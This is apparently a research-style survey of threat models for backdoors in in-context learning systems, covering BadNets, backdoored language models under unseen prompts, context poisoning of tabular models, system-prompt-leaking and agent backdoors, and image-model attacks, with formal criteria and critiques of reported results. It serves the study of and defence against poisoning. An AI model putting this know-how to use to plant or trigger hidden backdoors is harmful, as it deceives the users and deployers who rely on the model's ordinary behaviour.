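# Threat models for backdoors in in-context learning systems that accept any task

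## Backdoors, in-context learning and the parts of a threat model

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into it. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but switches to the attacker's behaviour when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a few bright pixels in the corner of an image or one odd word in a sentence. Research on backdoors began with models that do a single task, such as sorting pictures into ten classes. Many newer models do whatever task the user specifies in the input, and several of researchers' earlier assumptions about the attacker do not apply to them.

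Attackers usually install backdoors by poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks, defines a poisoning attack as interference with a model during its training. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning the attacker controls the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs.

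### A classifier with one job

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) worked out the idea for image classifiers. Its threat model has two parties, a user and an outside trainer, who is the attacker. The user wants a neural network for some task but lacks the computing power to train it, so she sends the trainer a description of the network and a training set, and the trainer returns the finished weights. Because she does not fully trust the trainer, she tests the network on a held-back validation set of images and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold she set in advance.

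The first experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images, so none of them would set it off by accident. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another, mixing triggered images with false labels into the training data. On clean images, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean data. On triggered images, the networks failed to give the attacker's digit at most 0.09% of the time, an attack success rate (ASR) above 99.9%. Later work usually reports the ASR, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the attacker's chosen output.

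A second experiment used American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted stop signs with the sticker to be classified as speed limit signs. Across three different stickers, the networks misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs this way. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

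Average accuracy may overstate how well these backdoors were hidden. The backdoored networks averaged 87.1% to 90.2% on clean signs, which Gu and colleagues call comparable to the 90.0% of the network without a backdoor. But in the network backdoored with one of the three stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked only the average would probably have accepted that network, while one who checked each class might not have. Whether a backdoored model "behaves normally" therefore depends on what the user measures, which becomes a much larger problem when the model can do many tasks.

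In a backdoor attack, the attacker compromises the model itself and so is free to choose the trigger. Adversarial examples, which are better known, require no tampering with the model because the attacker alters an input very slightly to exploit mistakes the model already makes.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, divides these into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, "this model has no exploitable backdoor" means little until one specifies who might have planted the backdoor and what that person could access or change.

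For the outsourced classifier Gu and colleagues state the goals exactly. Write $F_{\Theta}$ for the network with weights $\Theta$, $\Theta^{*}$ for the weights an honest trainer would have returned, and $\Theta^{adv}$ for the attacker's. The first goal is to pass the user's test:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \ge a^{*}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy, $D_{valid}$ the validation set and $a^{*}$ the user's threshold. The second concerns triggered inputs. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$ when the input $x$ contains the trigger, and let $l(x)$ be the label the attacker wants. Then for every such $x$

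$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^{*}}(x)$$

In words, the network gives the attacker's label where a clean network would have given a different one. For the stop signs, $l(x)$ is "speed limit". Some attackers only need the answer to be wrong. In a version of the traffic-sign attack with this goal, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 1.3%.

The paper doesn't list what the attacker knows, but most of it follows from the set-up. The attacker trains the network, and has the architecture and training data because the user sent them. The attacker also knows the classes, and knows that the user will give the network one image at a time and get back one label. This is close to white-box access, with only the user's private validation set missing.

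As for capabilities, the attacker may change anything about the training, whether by adding mislabelled data, altering the training settings or even setting the weights by hand. The attacker cannot change the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice, so a single network must both perform the intended task and detect the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, the researchers found groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was present.

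Someone must also be able to put the trigger into an input, a capability that is easy to overlook because it is needed long after training. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. For example, a backdoored sign reader does no harm until someone puts the trigger sticker on a stop sign.

*BadNets* already goes one step beyond a single fixed task. In its second scenario, the user downloads a trained network and retrains part of it for a related task (transfer learning). The attacker no longer knows the final set of labels, so the formal goal is only that the retrained network differ from an honest one on triggered inputs, not that it output a particular label. Gu, Liu and colleagues add in the journal version that the downloaded network must also stay accurate on its original task, so the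 attacker must look normal on both tasks.

The results were weaker too. After a user retrained the American network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches a strengthened variant, whose accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs but also to 68.3% on clean ones. So the backdoor survived the change of task, but it only lowered accuracy on triggered signs and no longer reliably controlled the output.

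### Setting the task in the input

With in-context learning, the user specifies a task by putting a few examples or an instruction into the input, and the model performs it without retraining or any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, distinguishes few-shot use, typically with 10 to 100 examples, from one-shot use, with a single example, and zero-shot use, with only an instruction in plain language. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 with only an instruction, 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with several.

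*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives a short prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews. The prompt starts with two completed pairs, called demonstrations, which label "Terrible Acting" as Negative and "A great film" as Positive. It ends with the query, "Fantastic movie!", whose label is left blank. The model continues the text, and a good one ranks Positive above Negative as the next word. The prompt contains no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the two pairs and the word "Sentiment" in front of each label. If the same reviews were paired with German translations, with "German" in front of each, the sensible continuation would be a translation of the third review.

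The user makes three choices here: which demonstrations to include, which words stand for the classes, and how to lay the whole thing out. With $C$ for the demonstrations, $l$ for the choice of label words (a different use of the letter from the attacker's label above) and $p$ for the layout, the prediction that was $F_{\Theta}(x)$ for the traffic-sign network becomes, in a slightly shortened form of the notation of Kandpal and colleagues,

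$$F_{\theta}(x;\, p, l, C)$$

Everything after the semicolon is the user's doing, and it arrives after the attacker has finished with the weights $\theta$.

Pictures needed more preparation because the outputs of vision tasks have so little in common. A depth estimate is a number for each pixel, a segmentation is a category for each pixel, and a denoised photograph is another photograph. *Images Speak in Images* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Painter, a model that represents every output as an image, with depth as a shade of grey and each category as a colour. During training, the model sees two input images and their two output images, all from the same task, with most of the output area hidden, and learns to fill in the hidden parts.

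A user gives Painter an example pair (such as a noisy photograph and its clean version), a query image, and a blank, which the model fills with the output for the query. If the example pair is instead a photograph and its depth map, the model produces a depth map of the same query image. Painter learned seven kinds of task this way, and Wang and colleagues show that it can also handle some out-of-domain tasks specified by the context alone, such as segmenting categories of object it was not trained on.

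Tables are the plainest case. *StreamTab* (2026), which uses such models to predict links in networks that change over time, writes the prediction as

$$s = f_{\theta}(x \mid C)$$

where $C$ is a set of labelled rows, $x$ a row with the same columns and no label, and $s$ the score for the positive class. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and a different $C$ gives the model different evidence about the task. This is no longer a niche technique. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), models of this type have overtaken gradient-boosted trees, for decades the default choice for tables, on standard benchmarks, and the company's own model accepts up to a million labelled rows.

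People who work with these models still call the labelled rows "training data", which can mislead because supplying them does not train the model. The rows serve as demonstrations, though there may be hundreds of thousands of them. The model can process them once, store the result and then use it to score new rows in under a second.

### Who supplies what

With a single-task classifier, the user receives one model from one source, and the only other component is the input. An in-context system has more components, and different people may control them.

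| Part | Single-task classifier | In-context system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The outside trainer, or whoever uploaded the network | The model's provider, or someone who altered a public copy and shared it again |
| Demonstrations | None at the time of use | The user, the developer of the application, or anyone who contributes labelled examples |
| Query | The user, or whatever is in front of the camera | The user, or an outsider whose text, image or record the user wants processed |
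| Trigger | The attacker, by way of the input | The attacker, by way of the query, and of the demonstrations too if the attacker controls them |

*Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on image models like Painter, which work with four images at a time. The paper argues that an attacker may control only the query image when the model is used, because someone else has chosen the example pair and the fourth image is blank. The trigger therefore has to go in the query image. The attacker has already tampered with the weights and needs nothing from the demonstrations.

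An attacker who supplies some of the demonstrations can instead plant the link between trigger and output there and leave the weights alone, which is called context poisoning. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested this on network-traffic records. Ten poisoned rows in a context of 2,000 gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 96% on the model TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on another, TabICL. The same attack had an ASR of zero against XGBoost, a conventional tree-based model, but that model was trained on clean data and never read the poisoned context. The result shows that the attack works through the context, but it isn't evidence that tree models resist poisoning. Context poisoning can also work without a trigger. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies an attacker who alters the context to flip the prediction for one chosen row.

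The official terms fit this case awkwardly because Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as happening during training, and no training takes place here. The closest item in their list of attacker capabilities for generative systems is resource control, the power to modify documents, web pages and other material that a model takes in while running. They list it separately from control of the training data and control of the model, which is useful because an attacker may have any one of these without the others.

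### Two assumptions that fail

Kandpal and colleagues write that the earlier attacks assume the model does a single task and has a fixed inference procedure, meaning that the user just passes a test input through the model. Neither assumption holds for a language model that learns in context.

In *BadNets*, the validation set $D_{valid}$ is a sample of the network's only task, so passing the user's test is nearly the same as looking normal. A model that accepts any task has no such set. The attacker has to decide which task to corrupt and what should happen when the trigger appears during a different task. For example, a word that forces a negative verdict on film reviews could appear in a paragraph that a user wants translated. The two attacker goals in *BadNets* (2017) do not cover that case. Kandpal and colleagues replace them with criteria that add a requirement about the model's other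 tasks.

The fixed procedure gives the attacker a label that stays the same between training and attack. For a traffic-sign network, that label could be "speed limit", one of its three outputs. In a prompt, the class is defined only by the words the user picks for it. One user may write "Negative", another "bad" and a third a single star, each with a different layout and different demonstrations, and the attacker must settle on the weights before seeing any of them. Wang and colleagues found that, with image models, the choice of example pair changes the result even when the task stays the same, so an attacker can't know in advance even the clean output for a given query.

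## When the attacker picks the task but not the prompt

Kandpal and colleagues presented their threat model at a 2023 ICML workshop and described it as the first work on backdoors in language models that users adapt through the prompt, without retraining. Two papers from May of that year study similar attacks. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NOTABLE*, built a backdoor designed to work with any task and prompt style, but for models that the user retrains on her own task. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, added poisoned examples to the training data of an instruction-following model and found that the effect spread to tasks they had not poisoned, but their prompts all used the same layout and fixed demonstrations. In Kandpal and colleagues' threat model, the user does not change the weights, and the attacker has never seen the prompt.

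### What the attacker fixes and what the user fixes

The attacker starts from the weights $\theta$ of a trained model and chooses a classification task $T$ to corrupt, a target class $y_t$, and a function $t$ that adds the trigger to a text. In the paper's leading example, the task is sentiment classification, the target class is negative, and $t$ inserts one word into the review. The attacker then changes the weights to $\hat\theta$ and passes the model on. The user picks the layout $p$, the label words $l$ and the demonstrations $C$.

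Let $h_\theta(v \mid s)$ be the score that the model gives to the word $v$ as the next word after the text $s$. To classify a query $x$, the user fills the layout with the texts of the demonstrations followed by the query (together $\mathbf{x}$), and with their labels, the last of which stays blank (together $\mathbf{y}$). The score for a class $y$ is then

$$f_{\theta}(y \mid x;\, p, l, C) = h_{\theta}\big(l(y) \mid p(\mathbf{x}, l(\mathbf{y}))\big)$$

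and the prediction is the class with the highest score:

$$F_{\theta}(x;\, p, l, C) = \arg\max_{y \in Y} f_{\theta}(y \mid x;\, p, l, C)$$

The prediction is always the label word with the highest score. If the model scores "Superb" highest after "Fantastic movie! Sentiment:", the prediction is still whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" scores higher. The attacker's target is a class, so the backdoor has to favour whichever word the user has chosen for that class.

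Kandpal and colleagues require the new weights to meet three criteria.

1. Attack success. On triggered examples of the target task, the model outputs the target class:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\hat\theta}(t(x);\, p, l, C) = y_t\big] \approx 1$$

2. Clean accuracy. On ordinary examples of the target task, the model is at least as accurate as the original:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\hat\theta}(x;\, p, l, C) = y\big] \ge P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\theta}(x;\, p, l, C) = y\big]$$

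3. Auxiliary performance. On other tasks, the model does at least as well as the original:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\hat\theta}(x;\, p, l, C), y\big) \ge \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\theta}(x;\, p, l, C), y\big)$$

Here $S$ is a measure suited to the auxiliary task, such as accuracy for classification or BLEU for translation. BLEU scores the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. All three criteria must hold for every reasonable choice of $p$, $l$ and $C$.

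Here the backdoored model has to match the original model, whereas *BadNets* required only that the network reach the user's threshold. This standard fits an attacker who alters a public model and shares the copy, because a suspicious user can download the original and run the same prompt on both.

### Which prompts count as reasonable

Kandpal and colleagues count a prompt as "reasonable" if it achieves non-trivial accuracy on the target task. People write prompts to get a task done, so the attacker's backdoor only needs to work on these. It can fail on prompts that nobody would keep, such as one whose layout cuts off the review, or one that swaps the label words by mistake so that positive reviews are labeled "Negative".

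The definition gives no number for "non-trivial" and doesn't say whether the accuracy is the original model's or the backdoored model's. This matters for two of the paper's own results. On a task with six types of question, the original 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 18% with the test prompt, about chance, while its backdoored copy scored 71%. On a task with 14 classes of encyclopedia entry, the original 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 39% and its backdoored copy 15%. The original model's accuracy seems the better standard, because if the backdoored model's were used, an attacker could evade all three criteria by ruining the model's accuracy on any prompt where the backdoor fails, since that prompt would no longer count as reasonable.

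The definition also needs adjusting for the third criterion, because a translation prompt can't be scored for accuracy on sentiment. Presumably, an auxiliary prompt is reasonable if it works for its own task.

A prompt can be accurate and still weaken the backdoor. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) notes that earlier backdoor research, including that of Kandpal and colleagues, did not address robustness to adversarial meta-prompts, which are instructions around the input that could stop the trigger from working. The 2023 paper by Kandpal and colleagues contains a mild case of this. The attack success rate fell when the demonstrations contained the trigger but kept their correct labels, and the definition allows such a prompt as long as it classifies clean reviews well.

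Testing a finite set of prompts cannot confirm that a backdoor works on all reasonable prompts, because others will remain untested, though a single failure is enough to refute the claim. Even with the layout and label words fixed, a user with 1,000 labelled reviews can choose and order four demonstrations in about a trillion ways.

Sampling supports a weaker claim. If the backdoor works on all 12 prompts drawn at random from those that users write, the 95% upper confidence bound on $q$, the share of such prompts on which it fails, is 22%, the solution of $(1-q)^{12} = 0.05$. With one prompt the bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative. Researchers usually write their test prompts themselves, so even these bounds don't strictly apply.

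The attacker can probably accept this, because a high average ASR over the prompts people actually use would be enough for most purposes. Measuring that average requires a fair idea of what those prompts look like.

### Attack success on unseen prompts

Kandpal and colleagues put backdoors into two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and into GPT-J, which has 6 billion. All three are small by present standards and were trained only to continue text, not to chat. The four target tasks were classifying film reviews by sentiment (two classes), news articles by topic (four), questions by type (six) and encyclopedia entries by subject (14). The trigger was a single token chosen at random from the vocabulary and placed at a random point in the text.

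Each test prompt contained four demonstrations and used a layout or label words that the attack had not used. To reduce variation between prompts, the researchers rescaled the scores by the model's answer to an empty input such as "N/A". They measured the attack success rate (ASR) only on inputs whose true class was not the target. The table gives the ASR for each model and task, followed in brackets by the rate at which the original model mistakenly gives the target class.

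| Target task | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| News topic | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Type of question | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
| Encyclopedia entry | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

Some of the results look different when compared with the figures in brackets. The smallest model's 48% ASR on film reviews is only 17 points above the rate the original model reached by accident. On encyclopedia entries, the attack lowered the same model's clean accuracy by 24 points but gave the attacker almost no control over it, with an ASR of 2%.

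The average ASR over the four tasks rises with model size, from 43% to 59% to 85%, but it doesn't rise on every task. On news topics, the ASR was much lower for the 6B model than for the 2.7B model, and on question types it was lower for the 2.7B model than for the smallest. Every task except sentiment had only one unseen prompt, so a low ASR could mean a weak backdoor or just an unlucky prompt.

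Sentiment was tested more thoroughly, with 12 unseen prompts. One differs from the attacker's prompt only in writing the label words in lower case. Others differ more. Some place the review inside a sentence about what a critic wrote, and others ask whether to recommend the film (yes or no) or whether to give it 0 or 5 stars. The 6B model's ASR exceeded 90% on all 12, while the smaller models' ASR varied more from prompt to prompt. Backdoors trained with two simpler methods worked with the attacker's own prompt but not always with the others.

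For each prompt, the researchers then compared the backdoored model's accuracy on clean reviews with its ASR. They report a strong correlation but give no coefficient. For each model, the prompt with the highest accuracy also had nearly the highest ASR. Developers typically try several prompts and keep the most accurate one, so on this evidence ordinary prompt tuning tends to select a prompt on which the backdoor works.

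I would not lean on that link too heavily, a cautious reader might say, and there is a specific reason for caution.

The correlation between accuracy and attack success comes from only a dozen prompts for one task. Accuracy was measured on the backdoored model, which had also trained on clean reviews in the attacker's layout, so a prompt that resembles that layout may score higher on both measures. If so, the correlation partly reflects this resemblance and may not hold for a user who tuned her prompt on the original model.

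### New layouts and new label words

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests changes to the layout and the label words separately, on the same 6B model and the same kind of film reviews. Its attack edits a small part of the weights directly. With the attacker's own prompt, the ASR was 100%. A new layout lowered it to 92.5% without demonstrations and left it at 100% with a few. Replacing the label word "Negative" with "Bad" lowered the ASR much more, to 58.3% without demonstrations and 79.2% with them.

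Across the two models and all the tasks that Li and colleagues tested, a new layout lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by under 5 percentage points on average, and new label words lowered it by about 20. They write that the ASR nearly always stayed above 90%, but only 14 of the 20 figures they report are above that level.

Demonstrations probably helped here because they show the model which words serve as labels. Kandpal and colleagues included four in each of their 12 prompts, so they never tested the harder case of new label words with no examples. Their 6B result is therefore compatible with the 58.3%, even though the model and the task are the same.

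Demonstrations can also stop a backdoor from working. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran a conventional fine-tuning attack on the 6B model with the same handful of examples. Its ASR was 95.0% without demonstrations and zero with them. The model's clean accuracy with demonstrations also fell from 92.7% to 49.1% on a two-class task, so the attack had largely destroyed its ability to do the task from examples.

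### System prompts in chat models

In a chat application, the developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. The developer and the user then each write part of the prompt, and the attacker knows neither of them.

Some of the clearest tests of this involve harmless backdoors. A model's owner can train it to give a secret reply to a secret query, as a fingerprint for recognising unlicensed copies. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested two existing fingerprints on three instruction-tuned models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used three short system prompts. One told the model to acknowledge the query, another told it to reason before answering, and the third told it which company was deploying it.

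One fingerprint uses eight random strings as queries and counts as present if at least one of them produces the reply. It survived the first two system prompts on every model. With the company prompt, it was present in none of five trials on the 1B model, one of five on the 3B model and all five on the 8B model. The other fingerprint uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with prescribed wrong answers. It survived the first two prompts on the 1B model but did not survive any of the three on the two larger models.

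A larger model kept one fingerprint better and lost the other more easily, which gives some reason not to generalise from the 2023 size effect. Detection is also a more lenient measure than ASR. When one reply in eight is enough, a trigger that usually fails can still get a perfect score, whereas a score of zero means it never worked in those trials.

Gloaguen and colleagues proposed a fingerprint with a much broader trigger, any query in French, and a faint statistical pattern in the replies. They detected it under all three system prompts on all three models. However, the detection test combines evidence from 1,000 queries, which doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer.

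*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a malicious backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and leaks the system prompt. Such a backdoor is only useful if it works with system prompts the attacker has not seen. It worked with realistic instructions absent from the poisoning data and with random strings of characters, although the model was less reliable at copying the random strings exactly.

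In agents, which are models that act through tools, whether a backdoor works can also depend on the harness, the software that builds the agent's context and carries out its actions. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the backdoor worked under every system prompt when the harness offered tools in one format, but in the text-based formats it worked only when the context showed a matching tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that tests in a chat interface cannot certify how the same model behaves in a different harness.

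The trigger's position in the prompt seems to matter less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger between the beginning, middle and end barely changed the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That helps an attacker who cannot control where the trigger appears. But words other than the original trigger also set off harmful replies, so the backdoor was less precise than the function $t$ suggests. A user might therefore set it off by accident and notice it.

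### What happens to the other tasks

On film reviews, the attack on Kandpal and colleagues' 6B model looks nearly perfect. Its ASR of 100% meets the first criterion, and the model's clean accuracy of 91%, compared with 92% for the original, misses the second by one point. The model's accuracy on question types and encyclopedia entries barely changed.

It fails the third criterion on the remaining two tasks. Accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60%, and German–English translation fell from 28.51 to 11.76 BLEU. Anyone who used this model for translation would see that something was wrong with it, even without the trigger.

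None of the 12 backdoored models strictly meets the third criterion, since each does worse than its original on at least one auxiliary task. Kandpal and colleagues write that most of them retain at least 75% of the original's performance. That fits their figures, but most of the exceptions are versions of the largest model. On translation, all four 6B versions fell below 75%, compared with one of the eight smaller ones. The largest model, whose backdoors carried over best between sentiment prompts, therefore also lost the most performance on other tasks.

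The drop in performance on other tasks seems to come from the method of attack, and a backdoor can avoid it. After Li and colleagues planted their sentiment backdoor in the 6B model, its exact-match score on CoQA's conversational questions was 55.5%, compared with 55.6% before. Planting the backdoor by conventional fine-tuning lowered the score to 37.5%, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new.

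All these auxiliary scores come from inputs without the trigger. Abad and colleagues object that Kandpal and colleagues measured the trigger's effect only on the target task, and so did not establish whether the backdoor also affects other tasks. The objection also applies to the formal criterion, which uses $x$ where it would need $t(x)$. Kandpal and colleagues say in prose that the backdoor should influence only triggered inputs from the target task, but a model could satisfy all three formulas and still answer "Negative" whenever a user asked it to translate a triggered sentence.

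A further condition would close the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\hat\theta}(t(x);\, p, l, C), y\big) \approx \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\theta}(t(x);\, p, l, C), y\big)$$

The original model also receives the triggered input, because a stray word can lower a translation's score even without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues ran tests of this kind on image models, and one result shows that testing on clean inputs can miss much of the damage a backdoor does to other tasks. They aimed a backdoor at segmentation. On clean images, the backdoored model scored 16% lower than the original model on a different task, picking out a single object. With the trigger present, it scored 97% lower on that task, a larger relative drop than the 90% on segmentation.

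## One target task or every task, including unseen ones

An attacker who backdoors a model that accepts any task must choose which tasks the trigger affects. Abad and colleagues describe two options for image models. A task-specific backdoor acts only when the trigger is present and the user has asked for the target task. A task-agnostic backdoor acts whenever the trigger is present, whatever task the user has asked for. This includes out-of-domain tasks, which were not in the model's training and are given only by the context.

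Both definitions are easy to write as equations. Let $t(x)$ be a query with the trigger, $C$ the context and $o$ the output the attacker wants. As before, $F_{\theta}$ is the original model and $F_{\hat\theta}$ the backdoored one. A task-specific backdoor with target task $T$ should satisfy

$$F_{\hat\theta}(t(x);\, C) \approx \begin{cases} o & \text{if } C \text{ specifies } T \\ F_{\theta}(t(x);\, C) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

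and a task-agnostic backdoor should satisfy

$$F_{\hat\theta}(t(x);\, C) \approx o \quad \text{for every } C$$

A task-specific backdoor fails if it spreads to other tasks, while a task-agnostic one fails if it doesn't spread far enough.

Some attackers may not mind if a backdoor meant for one task also affects others. If only the attacker uses the trigger, nobody else will see those effects. The effects matter more when the trigger can appear in ordinary inputs. For example, a car might run segmentation and depth estimation on the same camera frame, so a sticker meant to corrupt one would be in the input to both.

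### Four images and one trigger

Abad and colleagues attacked Painter, whose input is a grid of four images. The top row holds the example pair, such as a rainy photograph and the same scene without the rain, and the bottom row holds the query and a blank.

The attacker controls only the query, as when someone uploads a photograph to an app whose developer chose the example pair. The model therefore still receives correct information about the task, which a task-specific backdoor requires. The altered weights must combine the task from the top row with the trigger from the bottom row.

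In these experiments the trigger was a green square in the corner of the query, and the attacker's chosen output was a plain green image. The same output can serve for every task because all of Painter's outputs are images. With a language model, one output would not suit every task, since "Negative" can answer a question about sentiment but is not a translation. The meaning of the green image still depends on the task. According to Wang and colleagues, Painter's depth estimates come from averaging the three colour channels and scaling the result to between 0 and 10 metres. A pure green image would therefore place everything in the scene about 3.3 metres away.

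### Measuring damage to an image

The attack success rate (ASR) counts outputs that match the attacker's choice. Abad and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit images, which only look more or less alike. They measure degradation instead, meaning how much worse the backdoored model does on triggered queries than the original model does on clean ones:

$$\Delta = \frac{\psi(F_{\theta}, \text{clean}) - \psi(F_{\hat\theta}, \text{triggered})}{\psi(F_{\theta}, \text{clean})} \times 100$$

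Here $\psi$ is the usual measure for the task. For deraining, the removal of rain from photographs, it is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher is better. The original model scored 27.01 on clean queries. After an attack on deraining, the backdoored model scored 11.90 on triggered ones, a loss of

$$\frac{27.01 - 11.90}{27.01} \times 100 = 55.94\%$$

This does not mean that the output was 56% worse in any ordinary sense, because PSNR is logarithmic. *3S-Attack* (2025), which uses it to check how visible a trigger is, gives the formula

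$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

where MAX is the highest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared error. A fall of 15.11 decibels means that the squared error grew about 32-fold. If the original model had scored 40 decibels, the same 32-fold growth would have counted as a loss of only 38%.

The 55.94% drop also includes some damage that the trigger did not cause. The backdoored model scored 25.67 decibels on rainy photographs without the trigger, so 1.34 of the 15.11 decibels lost were not due to the trigger.

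Measures of error raise a different problem because they have no upper limit. One measure for depth estimation is the mean relative error, the average gap between predicted and true depth as a share of the true depth. In one attack it rose from 0.08 to 1.17, an increase of 13.6 times the original error, which the paper's abstract reports as a "13×" degradation. Another measure, the share of pixels with roughly the right depth, cannot fall below zero. In the same test it dropped from 0.95 to 0.15, a loss of 84%. Both figures are correct, but the 13-fold increase can't be compared with the 56% for deraining.

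Degradation measures how wrong the output is, so it also doesn't show whether the output was green. That suits an attacker who only wants errors, but this attacker wanted a particular image. Other researchers measure how close the output comes to the attacker's target image. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) uses a perceptual distance between the two. *MixBridge* (2025) counts an attack as successful when their similarity passes a threshold, so it can report an ASR again.

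An ASR is even simpler when the target is an empty output. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied models that outline a chosen object throughout a video. The attacker wants the outline to disappear, and the ASR is the share of frames in which it does. Abad and colleagues could have counted green images in much the same way.

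### The 30% threshold for success

A measure of degradation needs a cut-off to separate successful attacks from failed ones. To find one, Abad and colleagues took an image classifier with 72.63% accuracy and blended its test images with green. At 40% green, accuracy fell to about 50% and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, to about 0.70. They conclude that a loss of more than 30% could count as a successful attack.

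The reasoning for SSIM is clear enough, since an unaltered image scores 1. The paper also reports a 35.71% fall in PSNR at the same blend. But PSNR is infinite when no green is blended in, so the fall must be measured from some other value, which the paper does not state.

They also did not test whether 30% is a sensible cut-off for segmentation or depth, where the measures work differently. In the deraining attack, the choice of measure decides whether the attack on depth counts as a success. With the trigger present, one measure of depth error was 32% worse than the original model's, which would pass the cut-off, but the share of pixels with roughly the right depth was only 5% lower.

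### Does the backdoor stay on its target task?

Abad and colleagues built three task-specific backdoors, one each for low-light enhancement, deraining and semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as "road" or "sky". They tested each model on six tasks. Single-object segmentation, which picks out one object in an image, was the only out-of-domain task.

The table gives each model's score on clean queries, then its score on triggered ones. Both segmentation columns show the overlap with the correct regions, from 0 to 1. The low light, deraining and denoising columns give PSNR in decibels, and the depth column gives the share of pixels with roughly the right depth.

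| Target task | Segmentation | Low light | Deraining | Denoising | Depth | Single object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.49 | 22.26 | 27.01 | 22.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Segmentation | 0.48 → 0.05 | 21.63 → 14.95 | 26.10 → 20.54 | 21.01 → 13.19 | 0.94 → 0.56 | 0.61 → 0.02 |
| Low light | 0.49 → 0.49 | 22.00 → 12.84 | 25.67 → 21.72 | 21.92 → 16.19 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
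| Deraining | 0.49 → 0.48 | 22.26 → 18.19 | 25.67 → 11.90 | 21.67 → 15.05 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.76 |

Every backdoor damaged its target task, but the one aimed at segmentation also damaged other tasks. It damaged single-object segmentation more than segmentation itself and raised the mean relative error on depth estimation from 0.08 to 0.43.

The low-light and deraining backdoors spread much less. Neither had much effect on segmentation or depth, and single-object segmentation scores were the same with and without the trigger.

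The trigger lowered every score for low light, deraining and denoising, but the backdoor may not be the only cause. The green square hides part of the photograph, and PSNR is calculated over every pixel, so the square itself may lower the score. Abad and colleagues don't report the original model's scores on triggered photographs, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

The denoising results are particularly uncertain. Abad and colleagues report a PSNR of 22.89 and an SSIM of 0.20 for the original model, while Wang and colleagues, who built it, report 38.88 and 0.954 on the same benchmark. The two evaluations must have differed in some way, and a model that hardly denoises to begin with is a poor test of whether a backdoor prevents denoising.

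Abad and colleagues attribute the backdoor's spread to similarity between tasks. In-context learning lets a model apply what it has learned to related tasks, and they argue that the backdoor carries over in the same way. The attacks also used different numbers of poisoned examples, with 5,000 for segmentation, 3,250 for deraining and 121 for low light. But the deraining attack used nearly two-thirds as many as the segmentation attack and left segmentation and depth almost intact, so the number of examples alone is a weak explanation for the difference in spread.

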